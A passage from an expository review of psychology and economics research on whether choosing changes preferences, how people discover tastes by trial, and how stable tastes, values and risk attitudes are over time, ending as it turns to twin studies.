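In the first experiment, 21 people saw the names of 80 holiday destinations, one at a time, and imagined spending next year's holiday in each. They rated how happy they would be there, from 1 (unhappy) to 6 (extremely happy). The experimenters then told them that the study was about subliminal decisions, and showed them a real article on the subject to make this convincing. They said that the names of two destinations would flash up too briefly to see, and asked people to press a button for the one they preferred. The screen actually showed only strings of symbols, for two thousandths of a second. After each button press, two names appeared, such as Greece and Thailand, with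 a star above the one the person had supposedly picked. In about three-quarters of the pairs, the person had given both places the same rating.

These choices couldn't reflect any existing preference, because there was nothing to choose between. Yet when people rated the destinations again, they gave higher ratings than before to the ones they thought they had picked, while their ratings of the rejected ones did not change.

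In the second experiment, 19 other people rated the same destinations, but a computer chose between them at random. People saw both names, then a star next to the computer's pick, and pressed a button to show which it was. Their ratings of the computer's picks did not rise, and if anything fell slightly. However, the symbols had appeared only in the first experiment, and because strings like these often stand in for swear words, they might have made people's choices more emotional. The experimenters therefore repeated the computer version with the symbols on 20 more people, and again found no change. A combined analysis of all 60 people indicated that being picked raised a destination's rating only when people believed they had picked it themselves.

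The effect was small, however. After the blind choices, the average rating of the selected places rose by less than a tenth of a point on the six-point scale. The rise was statistically significant, but the difference between the changes for selected and rejected places fell short of the usual threshold. Groups of about 20 people are too small to rule out a modest effect of the computer's choices. The holidays were hypothetical, and Sharot and colleagues acknowledge that real consequences might change the outcome.

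The computer also differed from an AI assistant in that it chose at random, so its pick gave people no reason to think they would enjoy Greece more than Thailand. If an assistant knows a person's past trips, budget and dislikes, its pick gives her some reason to think she would enjoy it, and she might come to like it more as a result. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the choice is neither made by the person nor based on anything about her.

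Two years later, *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (Sharot, Fleming and colleagues, 2012) reported how long the change lasts. This time 19 people chose freely between destinations they could see, while a computer chose for 20 others. When the two destinations had started with equal ratings, the free choosers raised their rating of the one they picked straight away. Nine people from each group rated the destinations again two and a half to three years later. The free choosers still rated their picks higher than they had originally, while the other group's ratings of the computer's picks had not risen at either point.

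Free choices bring back Chen and Risen's problem, so the people in the computer group also made their own choices at the end, about six months after their last ratings. Their ratings of the places they chose had already risen in the first session, years earlier. Part of the rise in the free choosers' ratings must therefore have reflected what they already liked. But the free choosers' immediate rise was significantly larger than the computer group's, which suggests that choosing also raised the ratings.

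The evidence that the change lasts is weaker. Izuma and Murayama point out that Sharot and colleagues reported a significant difference from this control only for the immediate ratings, not for those made years later. A choice made three years later may also reflect less reliably what somebody liked at the start. The computer group does not independently confirm the earlier finding either, because some of its data had already appeared in the 2010 paper.

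Experience can also undo part of the effect. In a 1971 study of business school graduates, Victor Vroom and Edward Deci found that people overrated their chosen option less once they had experienced it, but their lower opinion of what they had rejected persisted.

### A test with real money

Economists estimate what people want from what they choose, so they would have a serious problem if each choice altered the next one. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, looked for such an effect using lotteries that paid real money. They registered their plan, and the journal reviewed it, before they collected any data.

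The experimenters needed to control what people chose without deceiving them, so they offered choices with an obvious right answer. One lottery offered a 32% chance of £4.70 and £1.50 otherwise. Some people chose between it and a plainly worse version, such as one with a 27% chance of the £4.70, while others chose between it and a plainly better version. Anyone who prefers more money to less would pick the original lottery over the worse version and reject it for the better one, whatever their attitude to risk. Everyone then chose between the original lottery and a new one that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse, such as a 38% chance of £3.70 and £1.70 otherwise. If choosing something makes people like it more, those who had just picked the original lottery should have picked it more often the second time than those who had rejected it.

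Each person did this with eight lotteries. Alós-Ferrer and Granic excluded everyone who had ever picked a plainly worse lottery, which left 586 people. Those who had earlier chosen the original lotteries picked them again 6.05 times out of 8 on average, and those who had earlier rejected them picked them 6.02 times. A separate group who had never seen the original lotteries picked them 6.06 times. Small changes in liking should matter most when two lotteries are almost equally attractive, but the earlier choice had no significant effect in these harder pairs either. In one of them, 47% of those who had earlier chosen the original lottery picked it, as did 47% of those who had earlier rejected it.

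An effect of 0.40 standard deviations, the average Enisman and colleagues found, would almost certainly have shown up in a sample of this size. Why did choosing change how much people liked holidays and faces, but not lotteries?

Part of the answer may be that the lotteries were fully described. Someone who rates "Greece" has to imagine the weather, the company and the cost, and can imagine them more favourably after picking it, whereas a 32% chance of £4.70 leaves no details to imagine. Alós-Ferrer and Granic also argue that ratings of loosely described, hypothetical options are noisy and easily swayed, and that economists should care about choices instead. A shift of less than a tenth of a point in a rating might never change what anyone picks. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in Johansson and colleagues' experiments people's later choices of faces changed as well.

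The first choices were also different because they involved no sacrifice. Someone who takes a 32% chance of £4.70 over a 27% chance of the same prize has nothing to feel uncomfortable about afterwards. People also learn nothing about their own tastes from this choice, since everyone would make it. Alós-Ferrer and Granic reply that the effect of merely choosing, as psychologists have described it, should have appeared anyway. Their result is good evidence that people don't automatically like something more once they have picked it, at least when they know exactly what they are getting. It leaves open whether choices that involve a trade-off change preferences, and most choices that people find hard involve one.

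### Why liking might follow choosing

Besides dissonance, another explanation is self-perception theory, which Daryl Bem put forward in 1967. According to the theory, people work out their own tastes partly as they would a stranger's, by observing behavior. Alós-Ferrer and Granic illustrate it with a shopper who isn't sure whether she likes a brand of shampoo. She remembers buying it before, but has forgotten that she was in a hurry that day or that it was on special offer. She concludes that she must have had a good reason and buys it again.

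A newer explanation is that people refine their values while they deliberate. They start with only a rough idea of how much they like each option. That is enough for an easy choice, but a close one makes them think harder, and their later ratings reflect the extra thought. On this view, people's values change before they choose, and the change helps them choose.

Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, tested the timing with 178 people and 100 snack foods. Everyone rated the snacks on a 100-point scale, went through 50 pairs of them, and rated them all again. One group clicked on the snack they preferred in each pair. A second group first rated both snacks on sliders and then clicked on one. A third group only rated them on sliders, and the snack they rated higher counted as their choice.

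In the second group, the ratings had already spread by 4.0 points when people clicked. By the final ratings, the spread had shrunk to 2.1 points, the same as in the group that never used sliders while choosing. In the third group, the spread shrank from 6.5 points to 2.2. The 6.5 probably overstates how much people's values changed, because the sliders determined which snack counted as chosen. Accidentally pushing a slider too far inflated a snack's rating and also made that snack more likely to count as chosen. The second group chose with a separate click, so its 4.0 is better evidence. Lee and Holyoak also ran simulations and, based on them, rejected random error alone as the explanation for the spreading.

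People whose ratings moved further apart while they deliberated also chose faster and with more confidence. When the first ratings were close, people often changed their minds. In the group that only clicked, 21% of these close choices went against the first ratings but agreed with the final ones, while only 10% agreed with the first ratings but went against the final ones. If the ratings were merely noisy, the two percentages should have been about equal.

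The three explanations lead to different expectations about the experiments above.

| What happens | Dissonance | Self-perception | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person makes a blind choice | liking rises, because she has committed herself to one of two equals | liking rises, because she thinks the choice shows her taste | no change, because she compared nothing |
| A computer chooses at random | no change | no change | no shift towards the computer's pick |
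| A person misses a swap and defends the wrong face | unclear, since nothing seems inconsistent to her | liking moves to the wrong face | no shift, unless giving reasons counts as deliberating |
| A person takes a plainly better lottery | little or no change | little or no change | little or no change |

Self-perception fits these four cases best. Johansson and colleagues favour it too, partly because of an eye-tracking study. Pupils widen when people are surprised or thinking hard, and participants' pupils widened when they noticed a swap but not when they missed one. This suggests that people who missed a swap weren't feeling the discomfort that dissonance theory requires. The infants are harder to explain by self-perception, since a child who can't yet talk probably doesn't reason about her own behaviour as she would about a stranger's. Perhaps the inference is much simpler than Bem's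 description suggests, or infants' preferences change for some other reason.

However, self-perception can't easily explain why the snack ratings moved apart before people had reported a choice, and refinement can't explain the blind choices. Both processes may be real, and they have different implications for whether people make preferences or find them. A person who refines her values may be getting a clearer view of something she already had, whereas a person who comes to prefer Greece because of a meaningless button press has acquired a preference with no basis in her earlier tastes.

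The difference matters for how to read the computer experiments. Sharot and colleagues grouped the destinations by whether the computer had picked them. If people had thought about Greece and Thailand and come to prefer one, the computer would still have picked the other one half the time, so the changes would have cancelled out in the averages. The results therefore show that people didn't adopt the computer's choices as their own preferences, but not whether people who look over the options and then let something else choose still work out which one they prefer.

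## How people find out what they like by trying things

People can choose between two holiday destinations without having been to either, but they often have to try something to find out whether they like it. Boots that feel fine on a shop carpet may hurt after ten miles, and people don't know whether they like sushi until they have eaten some. Economists call these experience goods because people can judge how much they value them only after trying them. If people already have tastes in such things but don't know them, much of their choosing is trial and error.

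### Plott's hypothesis

Charles Plott and David Grether had tried to discredit preference reversals and failed. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), Plott offered an explanation that kept economists' assumption of stable preferences, which he called the discovered preference hypothesis. It holds that people have consistent preferences but don't start out knowing them. Someone facing an unfamiliar task acts short-sightedly at first. With practice, feedback and something at stake, her choices become stable and reflect what she wanted all along.

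If Plott is right, anomalies should fade as people gain experience. In 2003, John List tested this on the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. At a sports memorabilia show, he gave each person one of two collectables at random and offered to swap it for the other. Because the handout was random, about half the people should have wanted to swap, whichever item was more popular. Ordinary collectors swapped much less often, but dealers swapped close to half the time. List also checked whether dealers were simply unusual to begin with, and found that trading experience itself reduced the effect.

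Feedback seems to matter more than repetition. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) cites experiments on the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. People who repeated the choices kept violating the theory just as often unless they saw how their gambles turned out.

But a trader can become more consistent without learning anything about her tastes. In *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, Braga and Starmer (2005) distinguish learning how a market works (institutional learning) from learning what one likes (value learning). A dealer who swaps freely may have learned that swapping is harmless without learning which collectable she would rather keep. Experience doesn't always help, as Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009) report in *Market experience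 eliminates some anomalies—and creates new ones*. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman also rejected Plott's hypothesis, although Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, points out that Kahneman and Tversky had once made a similar argument, that people would normally correct their departures from the standard theory if they could.

### A game with made-up fruit

Delaney and colleagues asked how much people would discover about their tastes if the hypothesis were true. They tested this by assigning tastes to 646 people in an online game in February 2018. Players spent a small income on bread and ten kinds of fictional fruit. Bread was always available and worth 65 points a unit. Each fruit had a fixed value for each player, between 50 and 80 points, but players at first saw only a guess, which could be wrong by up to 25 points for some players and up to 49 for others.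 After buying a unit of a fruit, they saw its true value.

Everything cost the same, and 1,000 points were worth a dollar. Each fruit had a 25% or 50% chance of being available in any round. Players had 10 or 20 rounds and could afford three or six units in each.

Most players learned most of their tastes. By the end of the 20-round game, players had tried about 87% of the fruits on average, and half had tried them all, compared with only 16% in the 10-round game. Sampling also slowed down, and three-quarters of players tried nothing new in the last five rounds of the longer game. Many of them had nothing left to try, but the figures imply that at least about a quarter of all players stopped with some fruits untried.

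Players had a reason to stop trying fruits, because buying one with a guessed value of 55 points instead of bread meant an expected loss of 10 points. A player could recover those points only if the fruit turned out to be good and enough rounds remained to benefit from it. Players were less likely to learn about a fruit if it was rarely on sale, had a low starting guess or had attractive alternatives. Those with smaller incomes or fewer rounds also learned about fewer fruits.

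Bigger errors in the guesses put players off some good fruits and tempted them to try some bad ones. A fruit worth 70 had a 39% chance of looking worse than bread if guesses could be wrong by up to 25 points, and a 44% chance if they could be wrong by up to 49. A fruit worth 60 had the same chances of looking better than bread.

A player who overrates a fruit soon buys it and discovers the mistake, but one who underrates it may never try it. So although players' guesses were about right on average at the start, by round 20 they were undervaluing the fruits they hadn't tried by about 15 points. By the end of the longer game, a third of the players had tried every fruit they thought was better than bread but had missed at least one that really was.

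These mistakes reduced players' earnings only slightly. In round 20, players earned 95.4% of what they could have earned. Ignorance doesn't explain all of the shortfall, because in 21% of all choices players took something they knew was worth less than another available item. But the game limited how much anyone could lose, since bread was worth 65 points and no fruit was worth more than 80. Jobs and houses differ more in value, and people try fewer of them.

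The game shows that people leave some tastes undiscovered even when those tastes are fixed and a single purchase is enough to learn each one. But because the experimenters supplied the values, we can't use it to learn whether people have hidden tastes in ordinary life.

### Settling on the wrong favourite

A perfectly rational person would also leave some things untried, according to Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*. They had set out the reasoning in a 2018 version of *Preference Discovery*, which assumes that learning is as easy as possible. The person knows which things she hasn't tried, learns her taste for each from one proper sample, and never forgets it. The sample must be reasonably large, since an atom of apple wouldn't show her whether she likes apples. She may still skip it because she can't spend the same part of her budget on something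 she already enjoys.

Suppose a woman's usual dish at a restaurant is worth 7 to her. She thinks another dish has a one in five chance of being worth 10, and would otherwise be worth 4. On average she expects 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 from it, so she gives up an expected 7 − 5.2 = 1.8 by trying it once. If it turns out to be worth 10, she gains 3 on every later visit. Each later visit therefore adds 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 to the expected benefit of trying it, and trying it is worthwhile only if she expects to return more than three times. She should order her usual dish if she is about to move away, cares little about future meals, or especially dislikes the risk of a bad one.

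If the other dish is worth 10 to her, she will never know. She will name her usual dish as her favourite in every survey and order it on every visit, so her preference will look settled by any ordinary test, even though she ranks the two dishes in the wrong order. Delaney and colleagues conclude that choices eventually stabilise, but not necessarily on the person's true preferences.

Two people with identical fixed tastes can end up with different lasting favourites because they tried different things. Different favourites are therefore good evidence that people construct their preferences rather than discover them only if both people have given all the options a fair trial.

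### Fifty choices of music

Unlike made-up fruit, real tastes have no correct value that an experimenter can look up, so researchers running a laboratory experiment with music had to infer them from people's choices and ratings. They asked 140 people, mostly university students, to choose a musical style 50 times. After each choice, people listened to a one-minute sample of that style and rated it out of ten. One group chose among pop/rock, classical, rap/R&B and jazz/blues. The other chose among traditional music from Africa, America, Europe and Asia, which the researchers expected few of them to know.

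In both groups, people sampled widely for about 12 rounds and then became choosier. The researchers measured this by squaring each style's share of a person's choices and adding up the squares. Scores range from 0.25, for someone who divides her choices equally among the four styles, to 1, for someone who always picks the same one. The average score rose from 0.42 in the first 12 rounds to 0.54 in the next 13 with familiar styles, and from 0.29 to 0.37 with unfamiliar ones. It barely changed in either group in the second half of the session.

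People in the unfamiliar group started with similar expectations of all four styles, judging by how often they had listened to each. As a group, they came to avoid the Asian music, which they also rated lowest. If people had simply grown fond of whatever they happened to hear first, they would have had no reason to all avoid the same style. It seems more likely that their existing tastes, formed by the music they grew up with, made these tracks less enjoyable, though they couldn't have predicted it.

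Sampling more widely did not always increase enjoyment. Among people hearing unfamiliar music, those who explored most in the early rounds enjoyed the whole session no more than the others. The explorers spent more time on music they disliked, while the others tired of hearing the same favourites. Average ratings fell in the second half of the session in both groups, even though people were exploring less by then. In their statistical model, the researchers treated this fall as boredom on top of a fixed underlying taste. That is plausible, but they assumed that taste was fixed and didn't test whether it was.

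### What a person can learn from breakfast

In both of these experiments, people could tell what they were reacting to. Ordinary experiences are more mixed, so after a good evening at a restaurant, it may be hard to say whether the food or the company made it good. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, work out mathematically what people can learn about their tastes from such experiences.

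In their model, a person has fixed tastes that she doesn't know. With two goods, her enjoyment on any occasion is

u = α + x₁β₁ + x₂β₂ + ε

Here x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of each good she has, and β₁ and β₂ are what a unit of each is worth to her. The baseline α is how she would feel with neither, which she already knows. ε is random noise, such as her mood that day, with variance σ². She remembers every occasion and estimates her tastes by least squares, choosing the β₁ and β₂ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual enjoyment.

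Now write her history as a table X, with a row for each occasion and a column for each good. The uncertainty in her estimates is

variance = σ² (X′X)⁻¹

If she either has a good or doesn't, X′X is a table of counts. Its diagonal entries show how often she has had each good, and the others show how often she has had each pair together. The ⁻¹ stands for the inverse, the matrix equivalent of dividing by the table. More experience generally makes her estimates more precise, but how much more depends on which goods she has had together.

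A woman always has coffee and a pastry together. If we leave out noise and the baseline for now, her enjoyment of the combination is 10. The coffee could be worth 6 and the pastry 4, or the coffee 3 and the pastry 7, and she can't find out which by repeating the same breakfast. (In the formula, X′X has no inverse.) When the pastries sell out one morning, she has coffee alone and her enjoyment is 6, so the pastry must be worth 4.

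With noise, one separate trial gives her only a rough idea. Suppose she has had the two together eight times and each alone once. Written row by row,

X′X = [9, 8; 8, 9] and (X′X)⁻¹ = 1/17 × [9, −8; −8, 9]

Her estimate for each item has a variance of 9σ²/17, or 0.53σ², while her estimate for the whole breakfast has a variance of only (9 − 8 − 8 + 9)σ²/17, or 0.12σ². She therefore has a good idea of how much she likes the breakfast but a poor idea of how much she likes each item. If she had instead had coffee alone on five of the ten mornings and a pastry alone on the other five, the variance for each item would have been 0.20σ².

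She would learn much more on the eleventh morning from coffee alone than from another coffee and pastry. Coffee alone would reduce the sum of the two variances from 1.06σ² to 0.73σ², while another coffee and pastry would reduce it only to 1.05σ².

Della Lena and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose a provider, such as a shop or a streaming service, decides which bundles a person gets but doesn't know her tastes. It would slow her learning most by offering more of the goods she already has most often in combination, which Della Lena and colleagues call popularity-biased bundles. It would speed up her learning most in one step by breaking the usual correlations, offering more of some goods and less of those that normally come with them. In the long run, she learns fastest by having each good on its own, equally often.

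The eigenvalues of X′X measure how much she has learned from each kind of variation in what she consumes. For the breakfasts, the eigenvalue is 17 for having more or less of both items together, and 1 for having more of one and less of the other. A new bundle of standard size adds 1 to the eigenvalue for the kind of variation it matches. Raising the smaller eigenvalue from 1 to 2 halves the uncertainty about how the two items compare, while raising the larger one from 17 to 18 hardly helps.

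A provider that knows a customer's tastes, and her mistakes about them, can stop her from learning what she likes at all. If she believes coffee is worth 7 and a pastry 3, when the true values are 6 and 4, a bundle of the two still gives her the 10 she expects on average. She can keep buying it for years without any systematic surprise to correct her.

All this describes an idealised learner who remembers every breakfast and weighs the evidence perfectly. Della Lena and colleagues don't test whether real people learn this way. But a less capable learner would presumably find it no easier to work out how much she likes each of two things she always has together.

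### Discovering a taste, acquiring one and forming a habit

Someone who comes to like a thing after trying it may have discovered a taste they already had or acquired a new one. Chapman and Gneezy (2024), in *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)*, describe a person who dislikes the idea of raw fish, tries sushi and finds the first bite delicious. They regard this as discovery because the taste was already there. But a person who finds coffee unpleasant, drinks it to fit in with friends and eventually enjoys it has acquired a taste. She may have come to like the flavour through familiarity, stopped noticing the bitterness, or learned to associate the flavour with the lift from caffeine.

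A habit can form without any change in taste. A student who cycles home after class every day may set off on her bicycle automatically, even on an evening when she has a dinner to go to. Someone who has gone to a gym for months may keep going because she now knows where to park and when the pool is quiet, even if she enjoys the exercise no more than when she started.

To separate liking an activity from wanting its results, Chapman and Gneezy suggest imagining a magic button that delivers the results without the activity. A coffee drinker has not acquired a taste for coffee if she would press the button for the caffeine, or for her friends' approval, and skip the coffee. If she has acquired the taste, she would happily drink good decaf alone.

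The button can't distinguish a discovered taste from an acquired one, because in both cases the person enjoys the activity for its own sake. Time is a better clue, since a person can discover a taste in one try but acquires one through repetition. But discovery can also be slow. Chapman and Gneezy count learning to love skiing as discovery because lessons give a beginner skill rather than a new taste, yet she may need many lessons before she stops being frightened. The woman who always has coffee with a pastry could also take years to discover that she likes the coffee.

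### Shoppers and movers

Past experience seems to affect people's preferences for a long time. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (2012), Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow studied American households that had moved between states where different brands of packaged goods were popular. The movers' purchases immediately shifted much of the way towards the local pattern, as one would expect when shops, prices and advertising change, but the rest of the gap took decades to close. The researchers attributed about 40% of the geographic variation in brands' market shares to lasting preferences formed through past experience.

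If people had fixed tastes and discovered them quickly, movers would soon have bought much the same brands as locals. One explanation for the lasting gap is that people acquire tastes and habits from the brands they live with. Another is that movers have fixed tastes but never try the local brands enough to discover them, as Delaney and colleagues' theory would allow. They may see little reason to try them, since a familiar brand is safe and a slightly better ketchup brings little benefit. Purchase data alone can't settle which explanation is right.

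People also revise their wants at the moment of buying. Klein, Walsh and Zhang (2025), in *Do I Really Want to Buy This?*, analysed the clicks of 1.67 million people looking at mobile phones on a Central Asian shopping site. The checkout page contains nothing that shoppers couldn't already have seen, yet 59% of the time they reached it, they did not go straight on to pay. Those who tried again tended to bring cheaper phones to the checkout each time. Klein and colleagues estimate that shoppers underestimate their own sensitivity to price by 29.8% before their first checkout and by 19% after two.

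They also used their model to predict the effect of a one-click button that lets shoppers skip this moment of reflection. The site would sell more phones, but once more than half of shoppers used the button, the average buyer would get 5% to 9% less value from her purchase.

This last figure depends on the assumption that a shopper who has been to the checkout knows her preferences better than one who hasn't. Klein and colleagues support their interpretation partly with research on the "pain of paying", the discomfort people feel when they part with money. But that discomfort might make price matter more to her at the checkout than it will during the years she uses the phone. The checkout page may help her discover that she is thrifty, or it may make her give more weight to money, just as being asked for a price does.

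### Fixed tastes that look constructed

Valuations can be unstable and depend on context even when a person's tastes never change. Suppose the woman who has had ten breakfasts now has coffee alone, and it turns out 1 point better than she expected. Her least-squares estimate for coffee rises by 9/26, or 0.35. Her estimate for pastry falls by 8/26, or 0.31, although she didn't eat one this time, because crediting coffee with more of her enjoyment of the eight joint breakfasts leaves less to credit to pastry. If she had always had them separately, her estimate for pastry wouldn't have changed.

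Della Lena and colleagues illustrate the same effect with box-office figures, treating films as bundles of actors and earnings as a measure of the audience's enjoyment. When they add *Thor: Ragnarok* to the data, the estimated value of Leonardo DiCaprio falls, even though he isn't in the film, because a chain of shared films connects him to Cate Blanchett, who is. Daniel Radcliffe and Rupert Grint appear in exactly the same films in the data, so nobody could work out from the earnings what each adds.

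If a psychologist asked the woman about pastries before and after that coffee, he or she would see her preference change for no obvious reason, and might conclude that she had made the preference up on the spot. Della Lena and colleagues argue that their model reproduces patterns often associated with constructed preferences, including shifting and locally inconsistent valuations.

It doesn't reproduce all of them, because a learner of this kind changes her mind only after a new experience. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students learned nothing new about the bets between choosing and pricing, so if they had merely been estimating fixed tastes, they should have ranked the bets the same way both times. Such a learner also wouldn't come to prefer Greece because of a meaningless button press.

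In Ariely and colleagues' study, the two groups' prices did not converge over nine rounds of the same unpleasant noise, although repeated experience alone should also bring people's valuations closer to their true tastes. A starting number had no detectable effect on how students ranked the noise among other annoyances, so they may have discovered how much they disliked it and still had to construct a price.

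## What tastes and values people have before they choose

The students' dislike of the noise seemed steadier than the prices they put on it. In 2008 Itamar Simonson, a Stanford marketing researcher who had helped show how context sways shoppers, argued that his field was neglecting such likes and dislikes, which he calls inherent preferences.

### Liking something before meeting it

Simonson defines inherent preferences as stable components of preference that reside in a person "even before being tested" (quoted in Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, 2008, *The Synthesis of Preference*). His own example was a pillow that attracted him at once. In *Regarding inherent preferences*, a reply to his critics, he adds liquorice and chilli peppers. He argues that before someone first tastes either, her make-up already largely determines how much she will like it, although the circumstances may mask her liking.

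In Simonson's view, a woman has components that together determine how she would react to chilli peppers, not an opinion of them stored in memory. These components might include how strongly she feels heat on her tongue and whether she enjoys intense sensations. They can change, so a man could lose a liking for liquorice between the ages of 20 and 50 without ever having eaten any.

Simonson thinks the design of experiments partly explains why they find so much construction, even if inherent preferences are common. He argues that people find it hard to judge a thing's value on its own, so they rely on whatever comparison is available, and experimenters choose tasks that bring this out. Most experiments also measure only the immediate effect. An experimental paper by Simon and colleagues (2008) supports this last point. They concluded that people construct preferences to serve the decision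 at hand, and that these preferences don't constrain their future decisions.

Kivetz and colleagues largely agree with Simonson but prefer to speak of dispositions towards broad qualities such as comfort, pleasure or speed. A computer buyer may have wanted a faster machine for years but work out how many processor cores she wants only when she is in the shop. They also point out that many context effects depend on existing preferences. For example, adding a plainly worse third option can push people towards the option it resembles, but only if they already see that it is worse.

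Amos Tversky and Simonson had combined the two influences in a formula in 1993:

V(x, S) = v(x) + θ × g(x, S)

Here v(x) is what option x is worth to a person regardless of the other options, g(x, S) is what it gains from the other options in the set S, and θ is the weight she gives to context. Suppose a soft pillow is worth 6 to her and a firm one 5, and a shop's display adds 2 to the firm one and nothing to the soft one. If θ is 0.3, the firm pillow scores 5.6 and she buys the soft one. If θ is 0.8, the firm pillow scores 6.6 and she buys it. If the soft pillow were worth 9 to her, she would buy it at either weight. So a person's existing preference can decide one purchase, while a display overrides a weaker preference in another.

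James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne, whose research Simonson was partly criticising, replied in *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) that constructed preferences can be stable, because someone can work out her answer afresh each time and keep getting the same one. They found the notion of an "inherent" preference unclear and argued for studying the conditions that make preferences stable instead. They also noted that context can affect how much people enjoy a thing, as well as how much they expect to enjoy it. This is a difficulty for Simonson's view that inherent preferences show most clearly when people experience the product.

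Kivetz and colleagues concede that his proposal is hard to test. One purchase can't show whether the pillow awakened a dormant preference or whether something about the shop made it attractive without his noticing. A better test would measure the supposed components of a preference in advance, such as tolerance for heat and bitterness, and use them to predict which people will like a food none of them has tried.

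### Asking the same people again

If people have tastes and values before anyone asks, they should give similar answers when asked again. Researchers usually measure this with a test-retest correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to everyone else and 0 if the first answers don't help predict the second.

*Characterizing Individual Differences in Sweet Taste Hedonics* measured bodily likes by having adults rate sweetened water and vanilla milk in repeated sessions. *Development and Validation of the Food Liking Questionnaire in a French-Canadian Population* measured liking for familiar goods by asking people twice how much they liked various foods. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed Dutch people from 2008 to 2020 and asked how important they found nine abstract values, such as security,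 power and benevolence.

Economists are more interested in patience and risk. Meier and Sprenger (2015), in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, asked people at a tax-help centre in Boston to choose between $50 later and a smaller sum sooner, and paid some of them what they had chosen. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 358 measures of appetite for risk. For some measures, people said how willing they were to take risks. For others, they chose between gambles or played risky games. Few people have much practice at these tasks, which makes the tasks the nearest thing here to unfamiliar goods.

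| What researchers measured | People | Time between answers | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for sweet drinks | 21 | separate sessions | 0.64 to 0.72 | *Characterizing Individual Differences in Sweet Taste Hedonics* |
| Liking for familiar foods | 139 | about six weeks | between 0.75 and 0.90 | *Development and Validation of the Food Liking Questionnaire in a French-Canadian Population* |
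| Importance of abstract values | 1,599 | 12 years | 0.44 on average | Leijen and colleagues |
| Choices between money sooner and later | about 200 | one year | about 0.5 | Meier and Sprenger |
| Self-reported willingness to take risks | 579,114 across all risk measures | various | 0.61 (95% interval 0.52 to 0.70), with change over time removed | Bagaïni and colleagues |
| Risky choices in set tasks | as above | various | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.34), with change over time removed | Bagaïni and colleagues |

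The sweet-drink figures are imprecise because they come from only 21 people. A correlation of 0.67 in a sample that small could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.85. The food questionnaire is better evidence, and choices of food also seem steady. In *Healthy decisions in the cued-attribute food choice paradigm have high test-retest reliability*, Barakchian, Raja Beharelle and Hare (2021) had 23 adults repeat a set of food choices five times in two weeks and found excellent agreement.

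People's stable answers about which foods they like don't always match how they rate those foods when they taste them. *Assessing Food Liking* compared questionnaire answers with ratings of real samples in Australia and Thailand. The two agreed closely for broccoli, but poorly for apple puree, chilli sauce and tom yum soup, with correlations below 0.40. Some of the mismatch may come from the samples, since a person who likes chilli sauce can dislike the brand tested.

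Values changed less over the 12 years than the correlation of 0.44 suggests. Even between neighbouring waves of the survey, one to three years apart, the average correlation was only 0.53. Most of the shortfall from 1 therefore appeared within a few years, which points to noisy answers or passing moods more than to slow change. The average 12-year correlation was higher for baby boomers (0.47) than for millennials, the youngest group (0.34). *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* reports a similar pattern in German survey data. People's ratings of conservation values, such as security and tradition, correlated at 0.46 between the first two waves, when they were in their early twenties, and at 0.72 between the last two, when they were in their forties.

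Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as layers, with passing wants in one and relatively persistent values in another. Yet people's liking for foods was steadier over six weeks than their values were over a year or two. The questionnaires and the time between measurements differ too much to rank the layers by these results, but the results don't support the idea that more abstract preferences are steadier.

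Time preferences fall in the middle. In Boston, 43% of people switched from the smaller sum to the $50 at exactly the same point when asked again a year later. Changes in income, employment or family did not predict who would give different answers, so Meier and Sprenger suspect that much of the instability is error. Their sample is small, so the true correlation between the two years' answers could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.6. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Test-Retest Reliability and Stability* (2024) pooled 39 samples and estimated a correlation of 0.67 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.72) for choices involving delayed or uncertain rewards. Agreement was highest when the retest came within a month.

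### Many measures of risk, little agreement

Preferences about risk are the hardest to defend as something people simply have. Two noisy measures of the same thing can't agree perfectly, but there is a formula for how well they should agree. It multiplies their reliabilities (the share of the differences between people that isn't random error) and takes the square root. For self-reports and set tasks this gives

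√(0.61 × 0.25) = 0.39

Bagaïni and colleagues found that different kinds of risk measures correlated at around 0.1 or lower. If these measures recorded a single attitude to risk and differed only by random error, the correlations should have been about four times as high. If people read off preferences they already have, correcting for error should recover one ranking, but here it doesn't.

People may instead have several attitudes to risk. Self-reports agreed better with one another, at 0.41, and measures of the same kind of risk tended to agree better than measures of different kinds. Reports of smoking had a reliability of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for reports of ethically risky behaviour. But these reports reflect more than taste. A smoker may be addicted, and a person without a car can't drive recklessly even if she would enjoy it. Scores on the gambling tasks may depend partly on how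 good people are with numbers.

### What twins have in common

Twin studies offer evidence about where stable tastes come from. Identical twins have almost the same DNA, while fraternal twins share half of theirs on average. If identical twins have more similar tastes than fraternal twins do, genes are a likely reason. Heritability is the share of the variation in a population that is associated with genetic differences. A rough estimate is twice the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. If those correlations are 0.60 and 0.35, the estimate is 2 × (0.60 − 0.35) = 0.50.

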